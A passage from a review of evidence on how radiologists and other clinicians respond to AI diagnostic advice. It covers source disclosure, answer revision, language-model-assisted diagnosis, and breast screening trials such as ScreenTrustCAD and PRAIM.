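Second readers seemed to benefit from knowing whether the first reader was an AI or a colleague. They corrected a mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew and in 13.6% when they didn't. These are shares of all readings, not of mistakes, and the reported test result fits 84 corrections in 440 readings against 60 in 440. Since there were only 880 readings, the two groups must include the cases where a human read first. According to the paper's abstract, the improvement came from disclosing that the first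 reader was an AI, but these figures can't separate that effect from the effect of disclosing that it was a colleague.

The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI, as first reader, had marked correctly. They dismissed none of the roughly 150 correct marks by radiologists. They knew the source in only seven of the 13 cases, so an aversion to AI can't easily explain the other six. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, and in at least one case the AI had also marked a harmless area in the other breast. Something about the AI's marks, or about the cancers it found, seems to have made the marks less convincing even when the readers didn't know the source.

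None of these rates would carry over to a screening service. Nearly two in five women in the study had cancer, which probably made the readers more vigilant, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. After adjusting to a realistic cancer rate of 0.6%, the researchers estimated that a service would recall 20.8% of women with the AI going first and 16.8% with a human going first, several times what the London centres recall. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy than the rates.

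### Experiments that hide or change the source

Two trials in other fields hid the source of the first reading. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) used 3,495 heart ultrasounds. An AI or a sonographer (a specialist who performs these scans) estimated what percentage of its blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and a cardiologist then confirmed or changed the estimate. Cardiologists changed it by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the AI's cases and 27.2% of the sonographers'.

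*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of newborn brain scans. Senior radiologists revised 5.5% of the AI's diagnoses and 20.7% of those made by junior radiologists. The final diagnoses were about equally accurate, matching the reference in 97.5% and 97.9% of cases.

In both trials, doctors corrected the AI less often than they corrected people, the reverse of what happened in Strasbourg. The most likely reason is the quality of the first readings. The AI for newborns was better than the junior radiologists, while the Strasbourg AI raised far more false alarms than the people it replaced.

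The cardiologists also had to guess who had made each estimate. They were right in 32% of cases, wrong in 24% and unsure in the rest. They changed the AI's estimate by an average of 3.6 points when they believed it came from an AI and 3.4 points when they believed it came from a sonographer, so suspecting an AI made very little difference. However, they guessed after finishing each case, so their changes could have influenced the guess.

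A low correction rate doesn't prove accuracy, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. The cardiologists' final figures differed from the AI's by 2.8 points on average, but from a cardiologist's earlier figures for the same scans by 6.3 points.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether labelling advice as AI-generated changes how physicians respond to it. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it. But the label had no clear effect on their diagnoses, and wrong advice misled them under either label. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received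 wrong advice.

So what radiologists say about AI advice can be a poor guide to how they use it, which is a reason to be cautious about the London trust survey. But unlike the London arbitrators, the participants in this experiment saw the advice before forming their own view.

Labeling advice as coming from an AI may make people decide more carefully. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked 46 members of the public to accept or reject advice about whether an X-ray showed a broken bone. People took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice supposedly came from an AI than when it supposedly came from other participants. A statistical model of their response times suggested that they wanted more evidence before deciding. They accepted the two kinds of advice equally often.

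Extra caution about AI does not always stop readers from following its wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions even though they believed the suggestions came from an AI.

### Hiding the answer from a second human

Hiding who gave an answer is different from hiding the answer itself. The evidence on hiding the answer comes mainly from pairs of human readers. Cooper and colleagues summarise a series of Dutch studies by Klompenhouwer and colleagues that compared second readers who could see the first reader's opinion with second readers who couldn't:

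| | First opinion hidden | First opinion visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every disagreement recalled: sensitivity | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| Every disagreement recalled: recall rate | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Third reader decides: sensitivity | 76% | 72.7% |
| Third reader decides: recall rate | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Third reader decides: PPV | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Hiding the first reader's opinion raised sensitivity considerably when the service recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. With a third reader, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. Those third readers also gave their verdicts afterwards, in a laboratory. In the much larger English data, where arbitration was part of normal work, sensitivity was almost the same whether the first opinion was hidden (82.4%) or visible (82.6%).

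Hiding the first reader's opinion creates more arbitrations, because second readers can no longer copy a recall. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers in England disagreed 38.6% of the time if the opinion was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible.

Who gave the opinion also matters when both readers are human. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* covers 83,265 screens at a Scottish service where second readers could choose whether to look at the first opinion and the first reader's name. They agreed more with colleagues who were more experienced than themselves and less with those who were less experienced. The researchers found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it found, but there were only 11 readers, and some pairs had read just over 100 cases together. The researchers suggest that seeing the first opinion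 could help newly qualified readers learn but would make the second reading less independent.

### Should arbitrators know which flag came from the AI?

An arbitrator has to know what the dispute is about, whereas a second reader can work without seeing the first answer. The London procedure, in which the arbitrators looked at the images before seeing the two opinions, is a reasonable compromise. A service could still show the two sets of marks without labelling their sources.

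The argument for hiding the source of the marks is that arbitrators would have to judge them on their merits and couldn't defer to a senior colleague or dismiss a machine. A trial meant to measure how good an AI's readings are also needs to hide the source, or it will measure the readers' attitudes as well.

But the source of a flag is also evidence of whether it is right. When only one party flags a case, the chance that the flag is right can depend heavily on which party raised it, as it did with the head scans from 18 hospitals. An arbitrator who knows that the AI hasn't seen the earlier mammograms can also check them.

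Hiding the source can also make the AI less useful. In a study by He and colleagues, the AI marked a single heartbeat, as a sonographer would, although it could have measured every one. The source might not stay hidden for long in a breast screening service, because readers could soon learn to recognise an AI by its tendency to mark calcifications.

On balance, the evidence favours telling arbitrators where a flag came from. In the Strasbourg study, readers who knew the source corrected more mistakes than readers who didn't, and dismissed only slightly more correct AI flags (seven, compared with six). But this is one small study without arbitrators, and a larger one might find that disclosing the source does some harm.

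The label would be more useful to arbitrators if they also knew how often flags raised only by the AI turn out to be right, and for which kinds of finding. The London researchers recommend giving readers feedback on the AI's predictions and the eventual outcomes. In live use, feedback on a cancer found at the next screening round would take about three years, but a service with old mammograms and complete follow-up could give its arbitrators this feedback before the AI goes live.

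## Experiments in which people revise their own answer

The London arbitrators ruled on other people's readings. A compulsory second look needs no arbitrator, because the dispute goes back to the person who committed to an answer. The drawback is that a person whose first answer was wrong has to recognise their own mistake.

### Measuring revisions

A beneficial revision changes a wrong answer to a right one after the person sees the AI's, and a harmful revision changes a right answer to a wrong one. Two rates describe how well someone handles yes/no disputes:

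- The correction rate is how often they adopt the AI's answer when it is right and theirs is wrong.
- The abandonment rate is how often they give up their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong.

The correction rate and the abandonment rate are H and F in the signal detection model described earlier. The net effect is the number of beneficial revisions minus the number of harmful ones, which depends on both rates and on how often the AI is right in a dispute. Someone with a correction rate of 60% and an abandonment rate of 30% gains 42 right answers and loses 9 if the AI is right in 70 of 100 disputes. If it is right in only 30, they gain 18 and lose 21.

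Some studies report only how often people end up agreeing with the AI, which doesn't show whether they benefited. In two experiments on videos of the bowel, both among the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues collected, readers switched to the AI's answer at similar rates (26% and 27% of disputes) but benefited much more in the first. In that experiment, 184 switches corrected a wrong answer and 61 replaced a right one, a net gain of 123 right answers in 931 disputes. In the second, 174 switches corrected a wrong answer and 141 replaced a right one, a net gain of 33 in 1,154 disputes.

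Rates from different studies are often hard to compare because they have different denominators. In another of the seven datasets, harmful revisions made up 5% of all readings, but 36% of the readings in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. The first figure is low mainly because most readings did not involve that combination.

For estimates on a scale, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Someone who moves from 40% to 50% after the AI suggests 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Like the agreement rate, this measures how much the advice influenced the person, not whether it helped. Treatment decisions are even harder to classify. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians often adapted the AI's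 recommendation instead of accepting or ignoring it, so counting how often they followed the advice would have missed part of its effect.

### The seven clinical datasets

In all seven of Campagner and colleagues' datasets, clinicians answered first, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. Twelve radiologists read 120 knee MRI scans, 21 clinicians read 20 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and seven orthopaedists looked for fractures on 12 spinal X-rays. Another 274 clinicians took part in three endoscopy video experiments on bleeding risk, inflammation of the small bowel and ulcerative colitis. Finally, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the colon and rectum. The rates and accuracies below are calculated from the published counts.

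| Dataset | AI | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Readers alone | AI alone | After revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 46 of 284 (16%) | 21 of 223 (9%) | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% |
| ECG | Simulated | 71 of 173 (41%) | 12 of 83 (14%) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| Bleeding risk | Simulated | 376 of 1,025 (37%) | 75 of 485 (15%) | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% |
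| Small bowel | Simulated | 184 of 534 (34%) | 61 of 397 (15%) | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 174 of 519 (34%) | 141 of 635 (22%) | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 38 of 47 (81%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% |
| Colorectal growths | Real | 827 of 1,078 (77%) | 540 of 1,494 (36%) | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% |

Revision made the readers more accurate in all seven datasets, but their final answers were more accurate than both their initial answers and the AI's only in the last three. In those three, the readers were already more accurate than the AI, so they only had to improve on their initial answers by making more beneficial revisions than harmful ones.

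In the other four experiments, the AI was more accurate than the readers alone. The theorem described earlier implies that readers can beat the AI only if they are right in most of the disputes in which they keep their own answer (leaving aside the few cases where they changed an answer the AI agreed with). Readers did not meet this condition. The knee readers kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disputes and were right in 202 of those. The bleeding-risk readers kept 1,059 answers, of which 410 were right.

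Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people may rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting it. In these four datasets, the problem seems to be nearly the opposite. Readers gave up at most 15% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but kept 59% to 84% of their wrong answers when it was right. With the same number of harmful revisions, the knee readers would have matched the AI by correcting 32% of their errors instead of 16%. The small bowel readers needed to correct 38% and corrected 34%, but the bleeding risk readers would have needed to correct 65%.

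The knee readers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Their signal detection sensitivity (d′) was about 0.33, slightly lower than the 0.43 for the average rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. They were much more reluctant to take advice, with a bias against it of about 1.15, compared with 0.63.

Five of the seven AIs were simulated. The researchers chose these AIs' answers, and therefore their accuracy, so they partly decided whether the AI would outperform the readers. Both real AIs are among the three successes, but two datasets are too few to show that people work better with real systems, especially since one had only 12 X-rays.

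The ulcerative colitis result is also weaker than it looks. Readers had 70 more correct answers after revision, but 37 of these came from cases where the AI had agreed with their first answer, so disagreement with the AI can't explain them.

The colorectal study, the largest of the seven, is *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). The endoscopists watched every clip again at least two weeks later, rather than immediately, this time with the AI's diagnosis on screen. People don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the changes would have happened without the AI. When both the endoscopist and the AI were wrong, the endoscopist was right the second time in 245 of 1,371 readings. Among the knee readers, this happened in one of 83 readings.

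Still, inconsistency alone wouldn't produce the pattern that Reverberi and colleagues found. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about 3.5 times as high in the second session as in the first when the AI was right, and fell by a little under half when it was wrong. So the endoscopists were responding to the quality of the advice as well as to the advice itself. The 72.9% figure may somewhat understate the AI's accuracy, because the counts include almost every reading and so presumably treat the clips on which it gave no clear diagnosis as errors.

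### Right answers lost to wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of the 560 pairs of estimates, the expert was right alone but wrong after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates are shares of all assessments, so they understate how often people abandon a right answer when the AI is wrong. The 28 experts were still more accurate overall with the AI.

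Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a much worse AI. It had performed well in the laboratory but got only 12 of 21 arm and hand examinations right on X-rays from a hospital. In the study, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones judged each image, saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and judged it again. Then they saw the AI's verdict on the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer.

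| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students: change in accuracy | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers: change in accuracy | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

Good advice helped both groups about equally, but wrong advice hurt the students more. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the first answers were about single images and the final ones about whole examinations, so seeing more images could account for some of the improvement. Each person also judged only three examinations, many of them on a phone.

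### Doctors and language models

In several recent studies, doctors diagnosed a written or filmed case, saw a language model's answer and could then revise their own. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5 (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*). Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors a customised GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs (*From Tool to Teammate*). Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior specialists diagnose 82 rare hormonal disorders before and after seeing the answers of PULSE, a medical model that searches the research literature (*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*).

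| Study | Measure | First answer | After seeing the AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among top three | 25.4% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | Score for diagnosis, reasoning and next steps | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues | Correct first-choice diagnosis | 34.6% (average) | 47.6–56.1% | 57.3% |

The doctors improved in all three studies, but none of the groups did better than the AI alone. (In Everett and colleagues' trial, the gap between the doctors with AI and the AI alone could be due to chance.)

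In the kidney trial, doctors corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis, a correction rate of 48%. They abandoned only one of 69 right answers after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to be all the answers that were right at first, including those that matched GPT-5's. If so, the abandonment rate among doctors who faced wrong advice was higher than one in 69, but probably still low, since there was only one harmful revision.

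Before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, the doctors in the AI group also did worse than the group without AI, getting 25.4% of their first answers right against 37.2%. This may be chance, but people who know they can change an answer later may also put less effort into the first one. That would make a committed judgment a weaker check on the AI than it appears. It would also inflate the 32-point improvement within the AI group, so the fairest estimate of the benefit is the 20-point difference between the two groups' final answers.

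Everett and colleagues scored doctors' answers on the final diagnosis and next steps before and after the doctors saw the AI's assessment. Scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. All but one of the falls were by one point out of four, while 29 of the rises were by two points or more.

Huang and colleagues report correction rates of 35% to 47%, which aren't directly comparable with the kidney doctors' 48% because Huang and colleagues divide by all the wrong first answers, including those that PULSE also got wrong and so couldn't have helped to correct. PULSE was right in 47 of the 82 cases, and the specialists' final answers were right in 37 to 43 of those 47. The specialists therefore accepted most of the good advice, and PULSE's errors were the main limit on their final accuracy.

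Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 doctors a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman with the same symptoms. After the doctors received GPT-4's advice, their accuracy on four questions rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. The trial randomised only which patient the doctors saw, so no group reconsidered its answers without AI, and reconsidering alone may account for some of the gain. The study also used only one case. When the researchers later repeated their questions with a newer version of ChatGPT, it sometimes gave a different answer about how urgently to refer the patient.

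In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their plans after seeing an AI's recommendations, which raised their adherence to clinical guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0% with few harmful changes. They improved mostly by adding tests, treatments and referrals they had left out. Guideline adherence favors this kind of advice, because a language model can easily list every recommended test, while a doctor in a short appointment has to choose among them.

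### Answering before or after seeing the AI

The trials with language models don't show that people do better when they answer before seeing the AI's answer, even if committing first protects them from bad advice. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's assessment before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's assessment first scored about nine percentage points higher. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, although this too could be due to chance.

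Part of the explanation may be that the AI was less independent when it went second. The doctors pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A service seeking a second opinion should therefore hide the human's answer from the AI as well as the AI's from the human.

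Huang and colleagues compared the five specialists who answered first with three other junior specialists and three trainees who had PULSE's output throughout. Both groups reached similar accuracy. But the results of those who answered first matched the AI's much more closely. Their correctness correlated with PULSE's at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the others. None of the five exceeded PULSE's accuracy of 57.3%, while at least one person who had its output from the start reached 62.2%. The groups were made up of different people and weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It does show that recording an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't guarantee that the final answer will be independent.

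*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This is also evidence against assuming that a strict sequence is more accurate, although handing off a case isn't quite the same as revising an answer.

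A service that sends disputes to an arbitrator has to record the person's answer before showing them the AI output, even if seeing the output first would make the person more accurate.

### What makes people revise well

People should defer to the AI more readily when they are unsure and the AI is confident. Reverberi and colleagues found that endoscopists did roughly this, weighing their confidence in their own diagnosis against how reliable the AI seemed on each clip. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists. The best results came when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI predictions worsened performance. Rajpurkar proposed showing the AI's prediction only when the clinician is unsure.

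Confidence is harder to interpret when people report it after seeing the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists who had been confident when working alone relied less on the AI, but higher confidence while using it was associated with more reliance. An AI that agrees with someone can make them more confident, so their confidence may be a result of the advice rather than a reason for following it.

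Expertise seems to protect people mainly from harmful revisions. In Rainey and colleagues' study, students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's verdict 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. Experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. The difference between novices and experts can be much larger when they see the AI's answer from the start. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read written breast imaging reports with an AI risk estimate attached. Junior residents chose the correct next step 77% of the time when the estimate was right, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong. For senior residents, the figures were 91% and 89%.

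However, less experienced doctors also have more errors to correct. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease before and after seeing a language model's suggestions. Blood specialists did clearly better than the others at first, but not significantly better afterwards. Five cases are too few to show that the groups had become equal. Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear effect of experience on the benefit from GPT-5, but their trial was too small to rule one out.

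Explanations have had mixed effects. On X-rays that showed an injury or disease, Rainey and colleagues' participants were right about 66% of the time alone, 58% after seeing a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and 72% once they also saw the AI's verdict. A heatmap may draw attention to the wrong place, or to nothing in particular, without telling people what the AI concluded. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the advice mattered a great deal. Compared with physicians who had no advice, those who saw a language model's standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but both differences could be due to chance.

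Telling people how accurate the AI is can help if they underestimate it, as it did in the fake hotel review task. But overall accuracy doesn't show which answers are wrong, so knowing it is more likely to reduce a general reluctance to rely on the AI than to improve judgment about a particular case.

The pathology experiment also tested time pressure by limiting the time for half of the images. Harmful revisions were no more frequent under the limit than without it, but they left the estimates further from the truth. The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had less time, but still gave slightly more to their own first estimate.

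### Whether reluctance helps or hurts

In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people rejected 80% of the AI's wrong advice but adopted only 34% of its correct advice. Someone who rarely changes their mind avoids most of the AI's mistakes but keeps most of their own, which can be seen as a safeguard or as a waste of good advice.

The colorectal study supports the first reading. When the endoscopists kept their own answer despite the AI's disagreement, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Always deferring to the AI would have lowered their accuracy from 76.9% to the AI's 72.9%. Reluctance to revise also protects against an AI that performs much worse in a hospital than in the laboratory, as Rainey and colleagues' AI did, especially before anyone has noticed the problem.

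The bleeding risk study supports the second, since participants who kept their original answers were right 410 times and wrong 649 times. In the kidney trial, doctors left 93 errors uncorrected even though GPT-5 had shown them the right diagnosis, and their final accuracy was 20 points below GPT-5's. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that recognising a correct suggestion may be a bigger bottleneck than the model's accuracy. As models improve, a growing share of the answers that people refuse to change will be wrong, at least on written cases like these, which give the AI all the relevant information, neatly organised.

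A service can check this for itself by sampling disputes in which its staff kept their own answer and finding out who was right. If the AI was right in more than half of them, staff reluctance to change their answers is reducing accuracy, and disputes of this kind are the ones to send to another reader. Where a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm, the service should count the two kinds of error separately, because the same person may be too slow to accept the AI's flags and too quick to accept its clearances.

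## Prospective trials and live use in breast screening

When an AI flags a woman's mammogram in live screening, radiologists decide whether to recall her for tests, which usually show whether she has cancer. If they dismiss the flag, she is not tested, so it takes years to learn whether they were right.

### Three readers and a meeting in Stockholm

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and Lunit's AI independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They could then see everything, including the AI's score and an outline of whatever it had marked.

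In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) had all three readings for every woman, so they could calculate the results for smaller teams of readers by excluding the women flagged only by readers outside the team.

| Initial readers | Discussed at a meeting | Recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
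| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |

Adding the AI to two radiologists led to 1,898 more discussions, 87 more recalls and 19 more cancers detected. Replacing one radiologist with the AI saved 55,581 readings but added 868 discussions, so it would save time overall if each extra discussion took less time than 64 readings. The radiologist and the AI together also detected 11 more cancers than two radiologists, with 73 fewer recalls.

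The result for replacing a radiologist is less secure than it looks because the people at the recall meeting knew about both radiologists' flags. Suppose the AI and the second radiologist flagged a woman, the first radiologist cleared her, and the meeting recalled her. She counts towards the result for "one radiologist and the AI" because the AI flagged her, but the meeting also had the second radiologist's flag, which wouldn't exist if the AI had replaced that radiologist. A later analysis of the trial lists 61 cancers that the AI and just one radiologist had flagged. If the second radiologist had flagged half of them, about 30 cancers depended partly on that radiologist, and losing 11 of those would cancel the gain. Replacing the radiologist could also have the opposite effect, since a meeting might take an AI flag more seriously when only one colleague has cleared the case.

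The hospital has since replaced one of its two radiologists with the AI in routine screening, so its meetings now have only one human reading to work with. Dembrower told a conference that the AI flagged more examinations than before, but that recalls fell and cancer detection rose, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024). Healthcare in Europe's *One AI, one radiologist* adds that radiologists no longer had to work evenings and weekends to clear a backlog. This appears to be a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, so other changes may have contributed, but the results are in the same direction as the trial's.

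### Did the meeting hold AI flags to a stricter standard?

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared how the meeting treated flags from different readers. The analysis covers 54,991 of the women and 235 of the 269 cancers. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 recalled | Cancers per 100 discussed |
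| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28 |

When only one reader had flagged a woman, the meeting was three times as likely to recall her if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

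The other rows show the same mismatch. When one radiologist had flagged a woman, a second radiologist's flag raised the chance of recall by 43 percentage points, and a flag from the AI raised it by 24. But the second radiologist's flag only tripled the share of women with a cancer diagnosis, while the AI's flag multiplied it by 20. The 629 women whom both radiologists flagged and the AI cleared had nine cancers between them, so the two radiologists were often raising the same false alarms. Dembrower says in Capio Sankt Göran's *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning* that radiologists tend to agree because they see the same things.

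This suggests that an AI flag had to look more suspicious than a radiologist's before people at the meeting would act on it. It doesn't prove this, because the percentages are averages over everyone recalled, and only borderline cases reveal the standard people applied.

The meeting could have produced the trial's averages by applying a single standard, recalling every woman with at least a 2% chance of cancer, whether the AI or a radiologist had flagged her. Suppose that of the 86 women recalled on the AI's flag alone, 40 had something plainly suspicious that both radiologists had overlooked, with a 45% chance of cancer, and the other 46 were borderline cases at 2%. That group would have about 19 cancers, or 22%. If the 263 women recalled on one radiologist's flag each had a 3.4% chance, they would have about nine cancers between them.

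Following up the women whom the meeting dismissed would help test whether it applied a single standard. If it did, and judged each woman's chances correctly, everyone it dismissed had a lower chance of cancer than everyone it recalled. The 1,800 women dismissed after a flag from the AI alone should then have a cancer rate below 3.4%, the average for women recalled on one radiologist's flag. If more than about 60 of them had a cancer that tests could have found, the single standard is ruled out. In the London reader study, 3.9% of the women on whom arbitrators overruled the AI were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, although some of those cancers were probably undetectable at the time of the mammogram.

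Even a high cancer rate among the dismissed women wouldn't show that the radiologists distrusted the AI. Like the London arbitrators, they may have looked where it pointed and seen nothing. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers accept this possibility. In the main trial report, they had offered another explanation, that the radiologists at the meeting were more inclined to dismiss a case because they knew two colleagues had cleared the mammogram. If so, they were giving weight to the number of human readers who had cleared it, and would have been just as suspicious of a lone flag from any third reader.

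Dembrower and colleagues planned to look for interval cancers over 23 months, a period that ended in May 2024 for the last women screened. The analysis was still pending in March 2025, and no results seem to have appeared since.

The ScreenTrustMRI trial gave an MRI to some women with normal mammograms but high AI scores. The women who had the MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure", as Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. The AI score selects women at high risk, which isn't quite the same as flagging a visible tumour, but the result still supports the idea that radiologists can't settle some of these disagreements by looking at the mammogram again. MRI takes too many resources to offer to everyone, as Gudmundsson (2026) notes in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, so a screening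 service has to choose whom to send.

### PRAIM: asking the same reader to look again

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a German rollout that is the largest live test of requiring radiologists to take a second look. A radiologist using the AI viewer first reads the mammogram without any marks. If the radiologist clears it but the AI's score is very high, the viewer outlines the suspicious area, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the alert. Accepting it flags the case and sends it to a consensus conference.

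The AI's makers, who were among the researchers, set the alert threshold so that only about 1.5% of examinations would exceed it. In the AI group, the numbers fell at each step:

| Step | Examinations |
| --- | --- |
| AI group | 260,739 |
| Score above the alert threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had cleared the case, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 |
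| Cancer | 204 |

That is one cancer for every 11 times a radiologist took a second look. The second looks were also quick. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations above the alert threshold, compared with 30 seconds on those where the AI gave neither an alert nor a "normal" tag. If the second look accounts for the whole difference, the alerts added about 13 minutes of reading per cancer found, plus the time for the conferences.

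The researchers probably overstate the benefit when they write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, because another radiologist also read every mammogram and may have flagged some of them. The difference in detection between the AI group and the control group is a better measure of the benefit, but that comparison also has problems.

#### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

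Some radiologists opened the AI viewer mainly for examinations already tagged as normal, so the control group contained a higher proportion of suspicious mammograms. To correct for this, the researchers gave most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with the AI as without it, given who the readers were and whether the AI had tagged the case as normal.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
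| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. So PRAIM's main finding, more cancers detected without more recalls, depends on the adjustment being right.

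Adjusting was reasonable, and the researchers tested their method on a fake intervention, for which it correctly showed almost no effect. But the adjustment treats all examinations without a "normal" tag as alike. Among these, 3.7% were above the alert threshold in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. Differences between sites or readers, which the adjustment covers, may explain this. If they don't, the 17.6% is somewhat too high because the AI group had slightly more cancers to find, an imbalance that random assignment would have avoided.

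The adjusted difference is one extra cancer per 1,000 women, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 1.7. The 204 cancers found after alerts amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so the alerts could account for most of the difference.

#### Disputes in the other direction

PRAIM also found that radiologists' flags rarely led to a cancer diagnosis when the AI had confidently classified the mammogram as normal. In the AI group, radiologists sent 8,032 examinations tagged "normal" to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer. That is about 400 conferences and 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three recalls per cancer for the alerts.

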